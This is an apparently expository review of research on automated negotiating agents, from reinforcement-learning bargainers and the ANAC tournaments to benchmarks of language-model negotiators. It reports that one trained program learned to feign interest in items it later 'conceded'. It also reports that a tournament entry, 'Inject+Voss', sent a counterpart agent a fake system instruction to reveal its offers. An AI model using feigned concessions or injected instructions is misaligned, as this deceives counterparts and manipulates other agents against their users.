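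Planning seems to have done more than help the program grab points. With planning alone, the program earned the same 7.9 points as with reward training alone, but its partner earned 5.5 instead of 4.7. Adding reward training to planning raised the Pareto rate by another 11 percentage points while the combined score fell slightly, which looks like grabbing again. Grabbing probably explains much of what reward training added to the Pareto rate, though confirming this would require the individual deals, not just averages.

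People were harder to negotiate with. When the program with both reward training and planning reached a deal with a person, it averaged 8.0 points and the person 7.1, for a total of 15.1. The imitator's deals with people averaged a total of 13.8. The difference may well reflect better trades, but so many of the first program's talks with people failed that its average probably leaves out many of its most one-sided demands. When failed talks count as zero, its combined average with people falls to 8.8 points, compared with 10.5 for the imitator and 10.6 for the program with planning alone.

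The likely cause is the training partner, a model that imitated people. The program often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. This worked on the imitator, but some people preferred zero points to giving in. The program also learned, without anyone programming it to, to feign interest in items that it later "conceded".

### Selfish and prosocial rewards

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) trained two neural network agents together without human data, over 500,000 batches of 128 games each. In each game, the agents divided up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each agent privately valued a unit of each type at between 0 and 10 points. Both scored zero if they failed to agree. The number of turns varied randomly between 4 and 10, because under a fixed limit the first agent could wait until the last moment and then make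 a lopsided offer that its partner had to accept.

The researchers varied the reward and the means of communication. A selfish agent's reward was its own utility, while a prosocial agent's was the sum of both agents' utilities. Some pairs could see each other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. Others used what economists call cheap talk, exchanging strings of symbols that had no built-in meaning and committed the sender to nothing. The table shows the average joint surplus share, except in the first cell, which shows the range of the middle half of results.

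| Reward | Proposals | Cheap talk | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 81–95% | 75% | 87% | 77% |
| Prosocial | 93% | 99% | 92% | 95% |

Simple rules also reach high percentages in this game. When values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a unit is worth 5 points on average to either agent, and the larger of the two agents' values averages about 6.8. If one agent takes everything, the pair therefore gets about 73% of the largest possible total. If it keeps only the item types worth at least 5 to it and leaves the rest, they get about 93%, even though it knows nothing about its partner.

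The selfish agents with cheap talk did little better than the first of these rules. They mostly repeated a single symbol and took turns taking the whole pile. Cao and colleagues connect this with the theory of cheap talk, in which messages stop carrying information once the parties' interests are far enough apart. The agents also had no memory of earlier games, so they couldn't punish each other for past lies. Selfish agents did better with binding proposals: each got more than half of the value it placed on the pile, and the share of the joint surplus that their proposals would capture rose as the talks went on.

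The prosocial agents learned to communicate, with the second sending information about its values and the first using it to choose the division. A separate program that read only the messages and the item counts could identify the second agent's values 81% of the time, compared with 20% for a guess without them. But prosocial pairs that couldn't communicate still captured 95% of the maximum joint value, so communication added only four percentage points.

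The cheap-talk pairs differed only in their reward, so the rise from 75% to 99% is good evidence that the reward matters a great deal. An owner still might not want a prosocial agent, because an agent that maximises the sum of both sides' rewards gives up every item when the other side values them all more highly.

A selfish agent can exploit a prosocial one. In one experiment, an agent trained with a community of 10 others, some selfish and some prosocial. When this agent was selfish and could identify its partners, it got 95% to 100% of its maximum possible score from the prosocial ones.

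### Programmed opponents can do the work

In Chang's 2020 dissertation, *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning*, two agents negotiated over three continuous issues, each of which they could split in any proportion. One agent valued the issues at 1, 2 and 3 points, and the other valued them at 3, 2 and 1. Each could get at most 6 points, and the deal with the largest Nash product gave them 4 each. The learner's reward was its own points, or −1 if the talks reached the 20-round deadline.

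Actor-critic learning uses one network to choose actions and another to estimate the expected reward. Chang trained one such pair to make offers and another to accept or reject them.

The learner's main opponents were programs that conceded on a fixed schedule. When the learner only had to choose which offer to accept, the efficiency of the deal depended on how the opponent conceded. The mean distance to the Pareto frontier was zero if the opponent gave up the issues it valued least first, and 0.54 if it chose randomly among offers with its target utility. The zero distance should therefore not be credited to the learner.

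The learner had more influence when it made the offers. Against an opponent that conceded at a steady pace, a learner that explored by sampling offers from a normal distribution averaged about 5 of its 6 possible points. Its distance from the Pareto frontier was 0.08, compared with 1.25 for random offers. With a beta distribution, the learner averaged only 3.6 points and the distance was 1.00. The reward was the same in both cases, so how an agent explores can determine whether it finds the frontier.

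Chang also trained two learners against each other, one that made offers and one that accepted or rejected them. At first the proposer kept most of the value and the responder accepted. After about 1,600 rounds of training, the responder began to let talks fail, even though both sides lost a point when that happened, and the proposer then became more generous. Game theorists call the responder's threat non-credible because carrying it out hurts the responder too. The deals became fairer, but Chang doesn't report how far they were from the Pareto frontier or how often the agents reached a deal, so the experiment is weak evidence about efficiency.

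Cooperation was clearest against a program that matched the learner's concessions, estimated its priorities and made each offer as attractive to it as possible. The pair came close to (4,4) in four moves, but much of this result was again due to the opponent. The weights on the issues also never changed, so the learner could memorise which issues to give up.

### Searching for deals that suit both sides

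Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023) again used the game with books, hats and balls in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents alternated offers for up to 10 turns and did not use language or learn from human games.

Training built up a pool of agents. In each round, the method chose a mixture of existing agents as opponents, trained a new agent to do as well as possible against that mixture, and added it to the pool. The new agent planned its moves by tree search. At each turn, it ran 300 simulations of how the talks might continue, each starting from a guess at its partner's private values made with help from a network trained on earlier games. It then made the move it had explored most often.

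This method can use the Nash product, from Nash's bargaining theory, in two places. The opponents can be a mixture that maximises it, and the search can rank outcomes by it instead of by the agent's own utility. In a three-player trading game, opponent mixtures chosen this way brought agents closest to the frontier. Of the agents the researchers selected for the game with books, hats and balls, the two most accommodating used the Nash product only in the search.

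The researchers compared 113 agents and chose five to play against people. "Selfish self-play" in the table is an agent trained on its own score against a copy of itself, without search.

| Agent | Score against its copy | Nash product against its copy | Score against people | People's score | Nash product with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish self-play | 4.85 | 23.5 | 6.50 | 5.86 | 38.1 |
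| Competitive 1 | 4.97 | 24.7 | 5.49 | 5.14 | 28.1 |
| Competitive 2 | 5.04 | 25.4 | 5.54 | 6.00 | 33.1 |
| Cooperative | 6.67 | 44.5 | 6.17 | 6.71 | 41.4 |
| Fair | 6.52 | 42.6 | 5.98 | 7.39 | 44.2 |

Two people playing each other averaged 6.93 points each, for a Nash product of about 48. Only the fair agent produced a total that Li and colleagues consider comparable, and it did so by giving its partner more than it kept. An owner would have earned half a point less with the fair agent than with the selfish one, though that gap is within the margin of error. The study reports no Pareto rate for these games, so the totals and Nash products have to serve as proxies.

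The published deal rates are 96.2% for games between agents and people and 99.8% for games between people. These rates exclude games that ran past the two-minute limit, which were 15.2% of games with agents and 6.3% of games between people. If those games count as failures, the rates fall to about 82% and 94%. Part of the difference arises because the researchers made the agents pause for about 10 seconds before each move.

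Even these human trials used only invented preferences. Participants read on the screen how many points each item was worth to them and received 10 cents per point.

The games between agents also show why owners might not choose the cooperative agent. Suppose two owners can each send either the cooperative agent or the first competitive one. These are the points each choice earns for the owner who makes it:

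| Choice | Other owner sends the cooperative agent | Other owner sends the competitive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agent | 6.67 | 4.43 |
| Competitive agent | 7.19 | 4.97 |

The competitive agent earns its owner more whatever the other owner does, so each owner has a reason not to use the existing technique for finding good deals. If both choose the competitive agent, each gets 4.97 points instead of the 6.67 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players end up worse off when each makes the choice that is best individually.

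### Why results change with a stranger

The agents trained by Stastny and colleagues did much worse with partners that followed a different standard of fairness. Relying on arbitrary signals can also make agents do worse with unfamiliar partners. Suppose two copies of an agent have learned that whoever asks for the hats first really wants them. They can use this signal to quickly agree on an efficient division. But a stranger may ask for the hats as a bluff, and the agent will then give away the wrong items.

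The agents trained by Cao and colleagues developed conventions of this kind. In one community, the same first agent learned to use cheap talk with five prosocial partners, but each pair used the symbols differently. The correlations between the pairs' patterns of use were weak, from about −0.2 to 0.3. Li and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their cooperative agent, whose Nash product fell from 44.5 against a copy of itself to 41.4 against people.

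Their selfish agent's score instead rose from 23.5 with a copy of itself to 38.1 with people, who were more accommodating than the aggressive copy. A self-play score can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate how well an agent will do with others.

Agents trained independently can still develop compatible conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) finds that, in simulated traffic, separately trained driving agents did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. Bargaining may leave more room for arbitrary signals than driving does, but the comparison is only suggestive.

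Training against a fixed partner avoids the private conventions that two learners can develop, but the agent may learn to exploit that partner's particular weaknesses. The program that repeated its demands to the imitator seems to have done this. Bergemann and colleagues still trained a language model against a fixed partner, partly because two models that adapt to each other can settle into a degenerate equilibrium.

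### Learning rules that shape the partner

A selfish learner normally treats its partner as part of the environment. It ignores that the partner is also learning, so it has no reason to be generous now to make the partner more generous later. Opponent shaping is a family of learning rules that take the partner's learning into account.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce the idea to a short formula. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the agent's average in the same situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment uses an adjusted advantage instead:

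adjusted advantage = *A*₁ + *βγ* × *P* × *A*₂

Here *A*₁ is the agent's own advantage from the action, *A*₂ is its partner's, and *P* is the discounted sum of the agent's own advantages from earlier moves. *β* sets the weight given to the partner's advantage, and *γ* is the discount factor.

Suppose an action leaves the agent 0.5 worse off and its partner 1 better off, and *βγ* is 0.5. Ordinary training discourages this action. If the past has gone well for the agent, with *P* = 2, the adjusted advantage is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.5, so training encourages the action. If the past has gone badly, with *P* = −2, the adjusted advantage is −1.5, so training discourages it more than ordinary training would. The agent learns to reward partners who have treated it well and punish those who haven't. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first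 and then copies the other player's last move.

The researchers also tested the rule in a simplified negotiation game. Both agents know what each item is worth to each of them, and they simultaneously demand a number from 0 to 5 for each item. An agent's share of an item is its own demand divided by the sum of the two demands, or by 5 if the sum is less than 5. Suppose one item is worth 5 points to agent A and 1 to agent B, and a second item is worth 1 to A and 5 to B. If both agents demand 5 for both items, each gets half of each item, worth 3 points in total. If each demands 5 for its favourite and 1 for the other item, each gets 4.33 points. But if one agent then switches to demanding 5 for both items, it gets 4.67 and its partner gets 2.67, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

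Agents given standard training on their own reward learned to demand a lot of everything. Agents trained on the sum of rewards did well with each other, but selfish agents exploited them, as in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and protected themselves against a partner that always made high demands.

This is promising, but the game leaves out most of what makes negotiation difficult. The values are public, so the agents have nothing to discover about each other, and every round ends in a division, so there is no deal rate to measure. The same two agents also meet 16 times in a row. The game's standard cooperative strategy falls short of the frontier too, because demanding 1 instead of 0 for the less valued item still loses 13% of the largest total. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) later applies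 the formula to investment policy and notes that it extends to more than two agents.

### When the problem changes

Most networks of this kind cannot handle a new set of issues, because their inputs and outputs have a fixed size. A network built for three types of item cannot take a fourth. In *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Renting, Moerland and colleagues (2024) solved this by representing each negotiation as a graph. Each issue is a point linked to further points for its possible settings, such as the available delivery dates. The network applies the same calculation at every point, so the number of issues can change without any redesign.

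The agent's reward was its own utility, and it trained for two million steps on random problems with between 200 and 1,000 possible deals. It negotiated for at most 40 rounds with each of four simple programs, three that conceded on a schedule and one that made random offers. The trained agent did well against all four on problems it had never seen.

*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) trains agents that first choose whom to approach and then choose an offer or no deal, with a reward only at the end. The reward is often still one-sided. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) runs a tournament of several kinds of negotiator, including a reinforcement-learning agent trained only on how good the closing price is for itself. By contrast, *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains language models and compares an agent's score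 with the best it could get from a deal that is efficient and leaves neither side envying the other's share.

The agent built by Renting and colleagues did much worse when they added entrants from a 2022 negotiation competition to its training and test partners. Its results fell even against the simple programs it had handled well before. The researchers suspect that it couldn't tell its opponents apart, since its input included only the latest offers and how often each side had proposed each setting. Many competition agents also play a game of chicken, in which each side holds out near the deadline for the other to give in. To do well against them, a learner must make a long series of almost meaningless moves before one that matters, and it is slow to discover such a sequence by trial and error. The study reports only utilities, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from failed talks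 and how much from bad deals.

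## Tournaments among many different negotiators

A tournament pairs agents by different developers on many bargaining problems. An agent cannot rely on conventions it developed with a copy of itself, and its developers don't know which partners it will meet. Every pairing is scored, so the results also show how much efficiency depends on which agents are paired. Early entrants were mostly hand-written programs, some of which learned during the negotiations. More recent tournaments use language models.

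### The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

The best-known contest of this kind is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, which started with seven teams in 2010 and had 24 by 2015 (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015*). *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) analyses the 2011 competition and provides the most detailed figures.

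Two agents take turns making offers on several issues and have three minutes to agree. Each has a preset utility function, a weighted sum over the issues that runs from 0 to 1, and knows nothing about the other's. If they fail to agree, both score zero. In four of the eight scenarios in the final, a deal lost value as time passed. The number of possible deals in a scenario ranged from three to 390,625.

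Agents were ranked only by their own average utility. The competition's software plots each negotiation against the Pareto frontier and the Nash point (the deal with the largest Nash product), but distance to either did not count. The organisers give a separate prize for joint utility, the sum of the two sides' utilities.

Baarslag and colleagues published the average score for every pairing of the eight finalists. The table shows what each finalist's opponents scored and the joint utility, both calculated from those averages. Agents appear in order of final ranking.

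| Agent | Own utility | Opponents' utility | Joint utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.75 | 0.61 | 1.36 |
| Gahboninho | 0.74 | 0.65 | 1.39 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.53 |
| AgentK2 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.38 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.40 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.34 |
| Nice Tit-For-Tat | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1.25 |

The winner, HardHeaded, ranked sixth by joint utility. IAMhaggler2011 was well ahead on that measure, mostly because its opponents did so well. Some of its lead probably came from reaching deals quickly, since it had the best score in the two scenarios where deals lost value fastest. Joint utility in this table combines the losses from poor terms, delay and failed talks, so it is broader than distance to the frontier.

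Joint utility depended at least as much on the partner as on the agent. HardHeaded averaged a joint utility of 1.52 when paired with IAMhaggler2011, but 1.15 when paired with a copy of itself, the second-lowest average of all 36 pairings.

ValueModelAgent, which used reinforcement learning to estimate its opponent's utilities, came last. It also had a fixed rule never to accept a deal worth less than 0.7 before discounting. It averaged 0.95 in a scenario about the features of a car, where both sides could get nearly everything they wanted. In a scenario about cutting electricity use, where the parties' interests clashed, it averaged 0.04, compared with 0.68 for the best agent. The rule probably explains the low score, because an agent that refuses everything below 0.7 will often end up with nothing when there is little to share.

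Rankings can also change when the opponents and scenarios change. *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* reports that DoNA, the runner-up in 2014, did worse than every other agent in a later experiment with fewer opponents and more varied scenarios.

### Guessing priorities from offers

An agent that doesn't know its opponent's utilities can estimate them from the opponent's offers, which is called opponent modelling. The agent usually assumes that its opponent gives up first what it values least.

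In the example of the three books, two hats and a ball, suppose B first asks for everything, then offers A one hat, then offers both, and keeps the books and the ball throughout. A counts how often B has held on to each item and concludes that B cares least about hats. If A wants 6 points, it can ask for both hats, or for one hat and all three books. B gets 8 points from the first deal and only 3 from the second. With the model, A can tell that B would prefer the first, so it proposes that deal, which B is more likely to accept.

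Even a purely selfish agent has a reason to look for efficient offers. HardHeaded behaved much like such an agent. It counted how often each option appeared in the opponent's offers and, among offers about equally good for itself, chose the one that looked best for the opponent. Nice Tit-For-Tat instead started with a set of preferences the opponent might have and updated their probabilities after each offer.

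These estimates can easily go wrong. BRAMAgent, for example, always opened by offering its favourite deal ten times. From these offers, the opponent could learn which option BRAMAgent liked best on each issue, but not which issues mattered most to it. An agent could also deliberately concede in a misleading order.

The 2011 results don't suggest that opponent models were decisive. TheNegotiator had no opponent model, yet its score was statistically indistinguishable from those of Nice Tit-For-Tat and BRAMAgent, which each had one, and its joint utility was the second-highest in the final. Gahboninho came second overall by proposing random deals above a target utility, a method fast enough to let it try a great many. But the finalists differed in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of a good opponent model. Cosentino and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which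 language models with knowledge of the other side's preferences made more efficient deals but more often failed to reach agreement.

### Learning which tactics to use

In *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues*, Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2020) combined several kinds of learning in an agent called ANESIA. ANESIA doesn't fully know what its user wants, because the user ranks only 5% or 10% of the possible deals. It therefore searches for a utility function that reproduces this ranking as closely as possible. In eight test scenarios, these functions put between 63% and 90% of deals in the right order.

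ANESIA's strategy starts as a template that divides the available time into phases and lists tactics for making and accepting offers in each. An automatic search fills in the length of the phases, the choice of tactics and their settings. It tests combinations against three entrants from earlier competitions and keeps those that give the user the highest utility. One tactic is to reject any offer below a minimum utility, which an actor-critic network adjusts during the negotiation. The network first trains on recorded negotiations by the 2019 winner, then learns from rewards based on ANESIA's own estimated utility.

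In one strategy that the search produced, ANESIA makes high demands for the first 40% of the time, then switches to offers that should be close to the Pareto frontier. It finds these offers with an evolutionary search for deals that no other deal beats on both its estimate of its user's utility and its estimate of the opponent's, which comes from a model based on counting. In the last tenth of the time, it takes the opponent's latest offer and changes only the issue that its user cares about least.

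The researchers ran 23,040 negotiations between ANESIA and eight entrants from the competitions of 2017 to 2019. The table shows some of the results. It also includes results from a separate run with a version of ANESIA whose network was not trained in advance.

| Agent | Distance to frontier | Deal rate | Own utility, deals only | Own utility, all talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANESIA | 0.17 | 51% | 0.95 | 0.66 |
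| ANESIA, no advance training | 0.17 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| PonpokoAgent | 0.18 | 74% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| FSEGA2019 | 0.17 | 83% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Agent33 | 0.07 | 93% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| AgentHerb | 0.01 | 100% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Bagga and colleagues conclude that ANESIA outperforms the past winners in both individual and joint utility. This conclusion is hard to accept because it relies on averages over successful negotiations, and ANESIA failed to reach a deal about half the time. When failed negotiations are included, five of its eight rivals earned more for their users, though four of those five had the advantage of knowing their users' true utilities.

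The joint utilities are even harder to compare. The joint utility of 0.82 for an entrant called AgentGP is lower than the 0.88 that AgentGP alone averaged in its deals, so it presumably counts some failed talks as zeros. ANESIA's 1.51 cannot, because ANESIA reached a deal only 51% of the time, and counting its failed talks as zeros would limit its joint utility to 1.02. AgentHerb always reached a deal, so its joint utility of 1.41 doesn't depend on how failed talks are counted. ANESIA's two utility figures imply that each side received about 0.36 when talks failed. On that basis, ANESIA's joint utility over all talks was about 1.12, well below AgentHerb's.

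AgentHerb came closest to the Pareto frontier, but it did so by giving nearly everything away, which makes it a poor model for an agent meant to serve its owner. RandomCounterOfferParty did much the same in the tournament by Renting and colleagues.

The two versions of ANESIA differ in whether the agent was trained in advance. Advance training made the agent hold out for better deals, and it got them, but its deal rate fell from 80% to 51% and its user ended up no better off. The agreements were also no closer to the Pareto frontier.

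### Which agents owners would choose

An agent can raise its own score by making efficient offers or by conceding less than its partner. Baarslag and colleagues measured the effect of conceding less by having 13 agents, including the finalists, bargain with a program that steadily lowered its demands. An agent's concession rate was 0 if it never asked for less than its ideal deal, and 1 if it conceded all the way to the program's ideal deal. HardHeaded's rate was 0.04 and IAMhaggler2011's was 0.42. Differences in this rate accounted for 86% of the variation in the agents' utility, and the agents that conceded least did best.

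This kind of toughness needn't waste much while there are soft partners to exploit, as the high joint utility of HardHeaded and IAMhaggler2011 shows. Tough agents waste more when they negotiate with each other, so the long-run effect of competition depends on which agents people would go on to use.

In empirical game theory, researchers have every agent play every other agent and a copy of itself, and record the average scores. They then treat the table of scores as a game in which each owner's only move is to pick an agent, and look for stable line-ups, or equilibria.

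Suppose two owners can each pick IAMhaggler2011 or Gahboninho. If both pick IAMhaggler2011, each gets a utility of 0.78. An owner who switches to Gahboninho gets 0.91 and leaves the other with 0.63, so both have a reason to switch, and then each gets 0.71. This is a milder prisoner's dilemma than the one with the agents trained by Li and colleagues, and competition lowers the pair's joint utility by about 8%.

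Baarslag and colleagues analysed tournaments of eight entrants, each using one of the top three agents. They found two stable line-ups, in which no entrant could score higher by switching agents alone. In the first, everyone uses Gahboninho, and 92% of possible starting line-ups lead there if entrants keep making the most profitable switch. In the second, six entrants use HardHeaded and two use IAMhaggler2011. A HardHeaded entrant averages 0.672 and would get 0.658 by switching to IAMhaggler2011, while an IAMhaggler2011 entrant averages 0.635 and would get 0.624 by switching to HardHeaded. The average across all eight entrants in this second line-up is about 15% lower than if they all used IAMhaggler2011.

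Selecting agents by individual score moderately reduces efficiency in this small set of agents. However, owners could choose only among existing agents, and adding more options can leave no stable outcome. When two owners could choose any of the eight finalists, no pair of choices was stable, and the best switches cycled through three pairings, none of which included HardHeaded, the tournament's winner.

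Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, applied the same method to nine language-model agents, along with agents trained by reinforcement learning and agents that follow simple rules. The agents again had to divide a set of items that they valued differently. The researchers estimated the scores for each pairing, found the equilibria, and repeated the calculation on resampled data to see how much chance affected the results.

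The agents were then judged in equilibrium by welfare (their joint utility), by fairness (whether either side envied the other's items), and by regret, which is how much an owner loses by using a given agent instead of the best available reply. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, had the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. Play against Tough, a rigid rule-based agent, revealed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models that a tournament with only cooperative partners might have missed. Adding strategic advice to the prompts reduced blatant mistakes. All of these models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the method. The ranking is also relative, so even the best agent can still leave a good deal of value unclaimed.

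### A contest between prompts

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest tournament of language-model negotiators so far, with more than 180,000 negotiations. The entrants all ran on the same model and differed only in their prompts, which members of the public wrote. The agents negotiated over a rental contract, a job offer and the sale of a chair (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). Bergemann and colleagues instead compared different models, in a round robin of 15,000 negotiations.

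The organisers scored each agent on the value it claimed for itself, the value it created jointly with its counterpart, the impression it made on the counterpart and how efficiently it negotiated. Value creation is the closest of these measures to joint surplus, and is most informative for the rental and job negotiations, which covered more than price.

To see what distinguished the successful prompts, the researchers had a language model rate each one for warmth and dominance on a scale from 0 to 100. Warm agents reached more deals. Dominant agents got more points for themselves when they reached a deal, but those deals created less total value. This is the clearest sign in the tournament that hard bargaining can worsen the terms of a deal as well as cause talks to fail. It is only a correlation, since people chose how warm or dominant to make their agents, and those who wrote warm prompts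 may also have written better ones in other respects.

One entry, "Inject+Voss", claimed more value than any other agent, but its counterparts' impressions of it were in the bottom 4% of the field, which hurt its overall ranking. It sent counterparts a fake system instruction to list three offers, from opening to final, and promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt called for ruthless tactics, drove away so many counterparts that it struggled to claim any value, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

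Before each negotiation, the overall winner, NegoMate, wrote an analysis of its own goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away point and the counterpart's likely priorities, as its prompt required. It was in the 99th percentile for value creation and the 93rd for value claiming, so the two do not have to conflict. But these percentiles compare it only with other entrants and do not measure how close its deals came to the Pareto frontier. NegoMate reached agreement in only 81% of its negotiations, though that was among the highest rates in the tournament.

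These results conflict less than they seem to with those of the earlier competition. In their 2015 review, Baarslag and colleagues concluded that agents should not be too nice, because uncooperative ones will exploit them. They used "nice" to mean willing to concede, whereas warmth in the later tournament is largely a matter of tone, which the earlier agents had no way to express. One of the successful entries, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. The scoring also differed, because Vaccaro and colleagues gave credit for the counterpart's satisfaction. This put an agent that took as much as it could at a disadvantage it would not have had in 2011.

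More capable models may be better at both creating and claiming value. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* finds, across more than 5,000 games between over 30 language models, that joint efficiency rises with capability, and so does the amount stronger agents extract from weaker ones.

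## Benchmarks of language models that were not trained to bargain

The simplest way to build a negotiating agent is to tell a general-purpose language model in a prompt what its owner wants. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports that tests of such agents on NegotiationArena, a platform from 2024, showed little variety in the models' strategies. Those models were much weaker than today's. The results below come from 2026.

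Models bargaining over a price usually reach a deal when some price is acceptable to both sides, as in the grocery experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues. Contracts with several terms are a harder test, because the agents can agree on one deal when another would have been better for one side and no worse for the other.

### Contracts with hidden priorities

AgenticPay, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has 160 negotiation tasks, 40 each for online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. A quarter of the tasks have one buyer and one seller. The rest have several buyers, several sellers or both.

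Each agent's prompt lists what every term is worth to it in money, and the other side can't see these weights. The utilities are simple sums:

buyer's utility = value of the product − price + value of the other terms to the buyer

seller's utility = price − cost of the product + value of the other terms to the seller

The price cancels when the buyer's and seller's payoffs are added, so the maximum joint surplus is the product's value minus its cost, plus the highest combined value available on each remaining term.

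Suppose the bicycle is worth $100 to the buyer and $60 to the seller, so selling it creates a combined gain of $40. Delivery can take from one to seven days, and each day costs the buyer $3 and saves the seller $1, which lowers the combined gain by $2. A right to return the bicycle is worth $8 to the buyer and costs the seller $3, which raises the combined gain by $5. The best contract has one-day delivery and a right of return, for a combined gain of $40 − $2 + $5 = $43.

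Two agents that split the difference on delivery and leave out returns will agree on four days and, say, a price of $80. The buyer gains $8 and the seller $24, for a total of $32, which is 74% of the maximum. With one-day delivery, returns and a price of $87, the buyer would gain $18 and the seller $25.

Because the utilities are linear, the best setting for a term like delivery time is one of the two extremes, unless the parties' weights cancel exactly. The benchmark therefore penalises agents that habitually settle on middle values.

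Liu and colleagues tested five models, each playing both sides. Three of them, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, date from February and March 2026. The other two, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and InternVL3-38B, are smaller models with downloadable weights. In the contracts the agents agreed on, the mean joint surplus share ranged from 57% for InternVL3-38B to 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

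Few of these contracts were close to the Pareto frontier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest Pareto rate, at 21.2%, and GPT-5.4 had 14.5%, even though deals within 5% of the maximum counted as efficient. For comparison, if each of the three non-price terms in the shopping tasks had two possible settings, an agent choosing at random would find the best combination 12.5% of the time.

Even fewer deals were both efficient and balanced. A deal counted as fair and efficient if it was near the frontier and neither side took more than about 72% of the surplus. At most 8.9% of any model's agreements met both criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar rates, 8.5% and 8.1%, because more of Claude's efficient deals were lopsided.

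In the next table, failed negotiations and deals that left either side worse off than no deal count as zero surplus. GlobalScore is the benchmark's main measure.

| Model | Joint surplus share, all negotiations | Negotiations that timed out | GlobalScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 54% | 0.6% | 42.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 7.5% | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 3.1% | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 35% | 5.7% | 25.1 |
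| InternVL3-38B | 29% | 8.2% | 22.9 |

Liu and colleagues are right that good agreements are hard to reach, but they overrate the weaker models when they conclude from the low timeout rates that reaching any agreement is easy. InternVL3-38B averaged 57% when it reached agreement. Timeouts alone would lower that average only to about 52%, but it fell to 29%, which suggests that around four in ten of its negotiations ended in a contract that one side should have refused.

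Scores on the market tasks somewhat exaggerate how much value the models waste, because the benchmark compares each deal with the best contract that any buyer and seller in the market could have made. A pair that finds its own best contract still falls short if another pair had more to gain, so the scores reflect the choice of partner as well as the choice of terms. The one-to-one tasks avoid this problem, and in them the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, captured only 58% of the surplus.

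### Why GlobalScore is not an efficiency measure

For a deal in round *t* that leaves neither side worse off, the formula is:

GlobalScore = 0.99^(*t* − 1) × (20 + 80 × 4 × *b* × *s*)

Here *b* and *s* are the gains of the buyer and the seller as fractions of the maximum joint surplus. The first factor penalises delay, the 20 points reward any acceptable deal, and the rest is a scaled Nash product. These are the scores of some deals made in the first round:

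| Deal | Joint surplus share | GlobalScore |
|---|---|---|
| Whole surplus, split evenly | 100% | 100 |
| Two thirds of the surplus, split evenly | 67% | 56 |
| Whole surplus, split 90 to 10 | 100% | 49 |
| A tenth of the surplus, split evenly | 10% | 21 |

Under GlobalScore, an efficient but lopsided deal scores lower than one that wastes a third of the value. A nearly worthless deal gets 21 points, while failing to agree within the 20 rounds loses only 2.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score of 42.3 therefore doesn't mean it captured 42% of the surplus. GlobalScore also ranks GPT-5.4 above Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Claude captured slightly more joint surplus and reached the Pareto frontier more often.

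Someone buying negotiation software might reasonably care about fairness and speed as well as efficiency, but they can't tell from a single combined score which of the three is missing.

### Small models and a simple trade

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* uses a much simpler task, which shows that splitting each good equally can be inefficient. Two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. If each takes all of its favourite good, they get 200 apiece, for a total of 400. If they split both goods in half, the total is 300, or 75% of the maximum.

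A score in the seventies is not evidence of skill, because a random division would also average 75%. Even the worst division, in which each agent gets only the good it values less, scores 50%.

The study tested two small models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, in 30 negotiations per condition. When the agents talked freely and reached a deal, they averaged 75.3% and 76.1% of the maximum. In one transcript, an agent ended up with 60 units of A and 40 of B, which is worth 80% with the values above, so the agents had moved toward the maximum but stopped well short of it.

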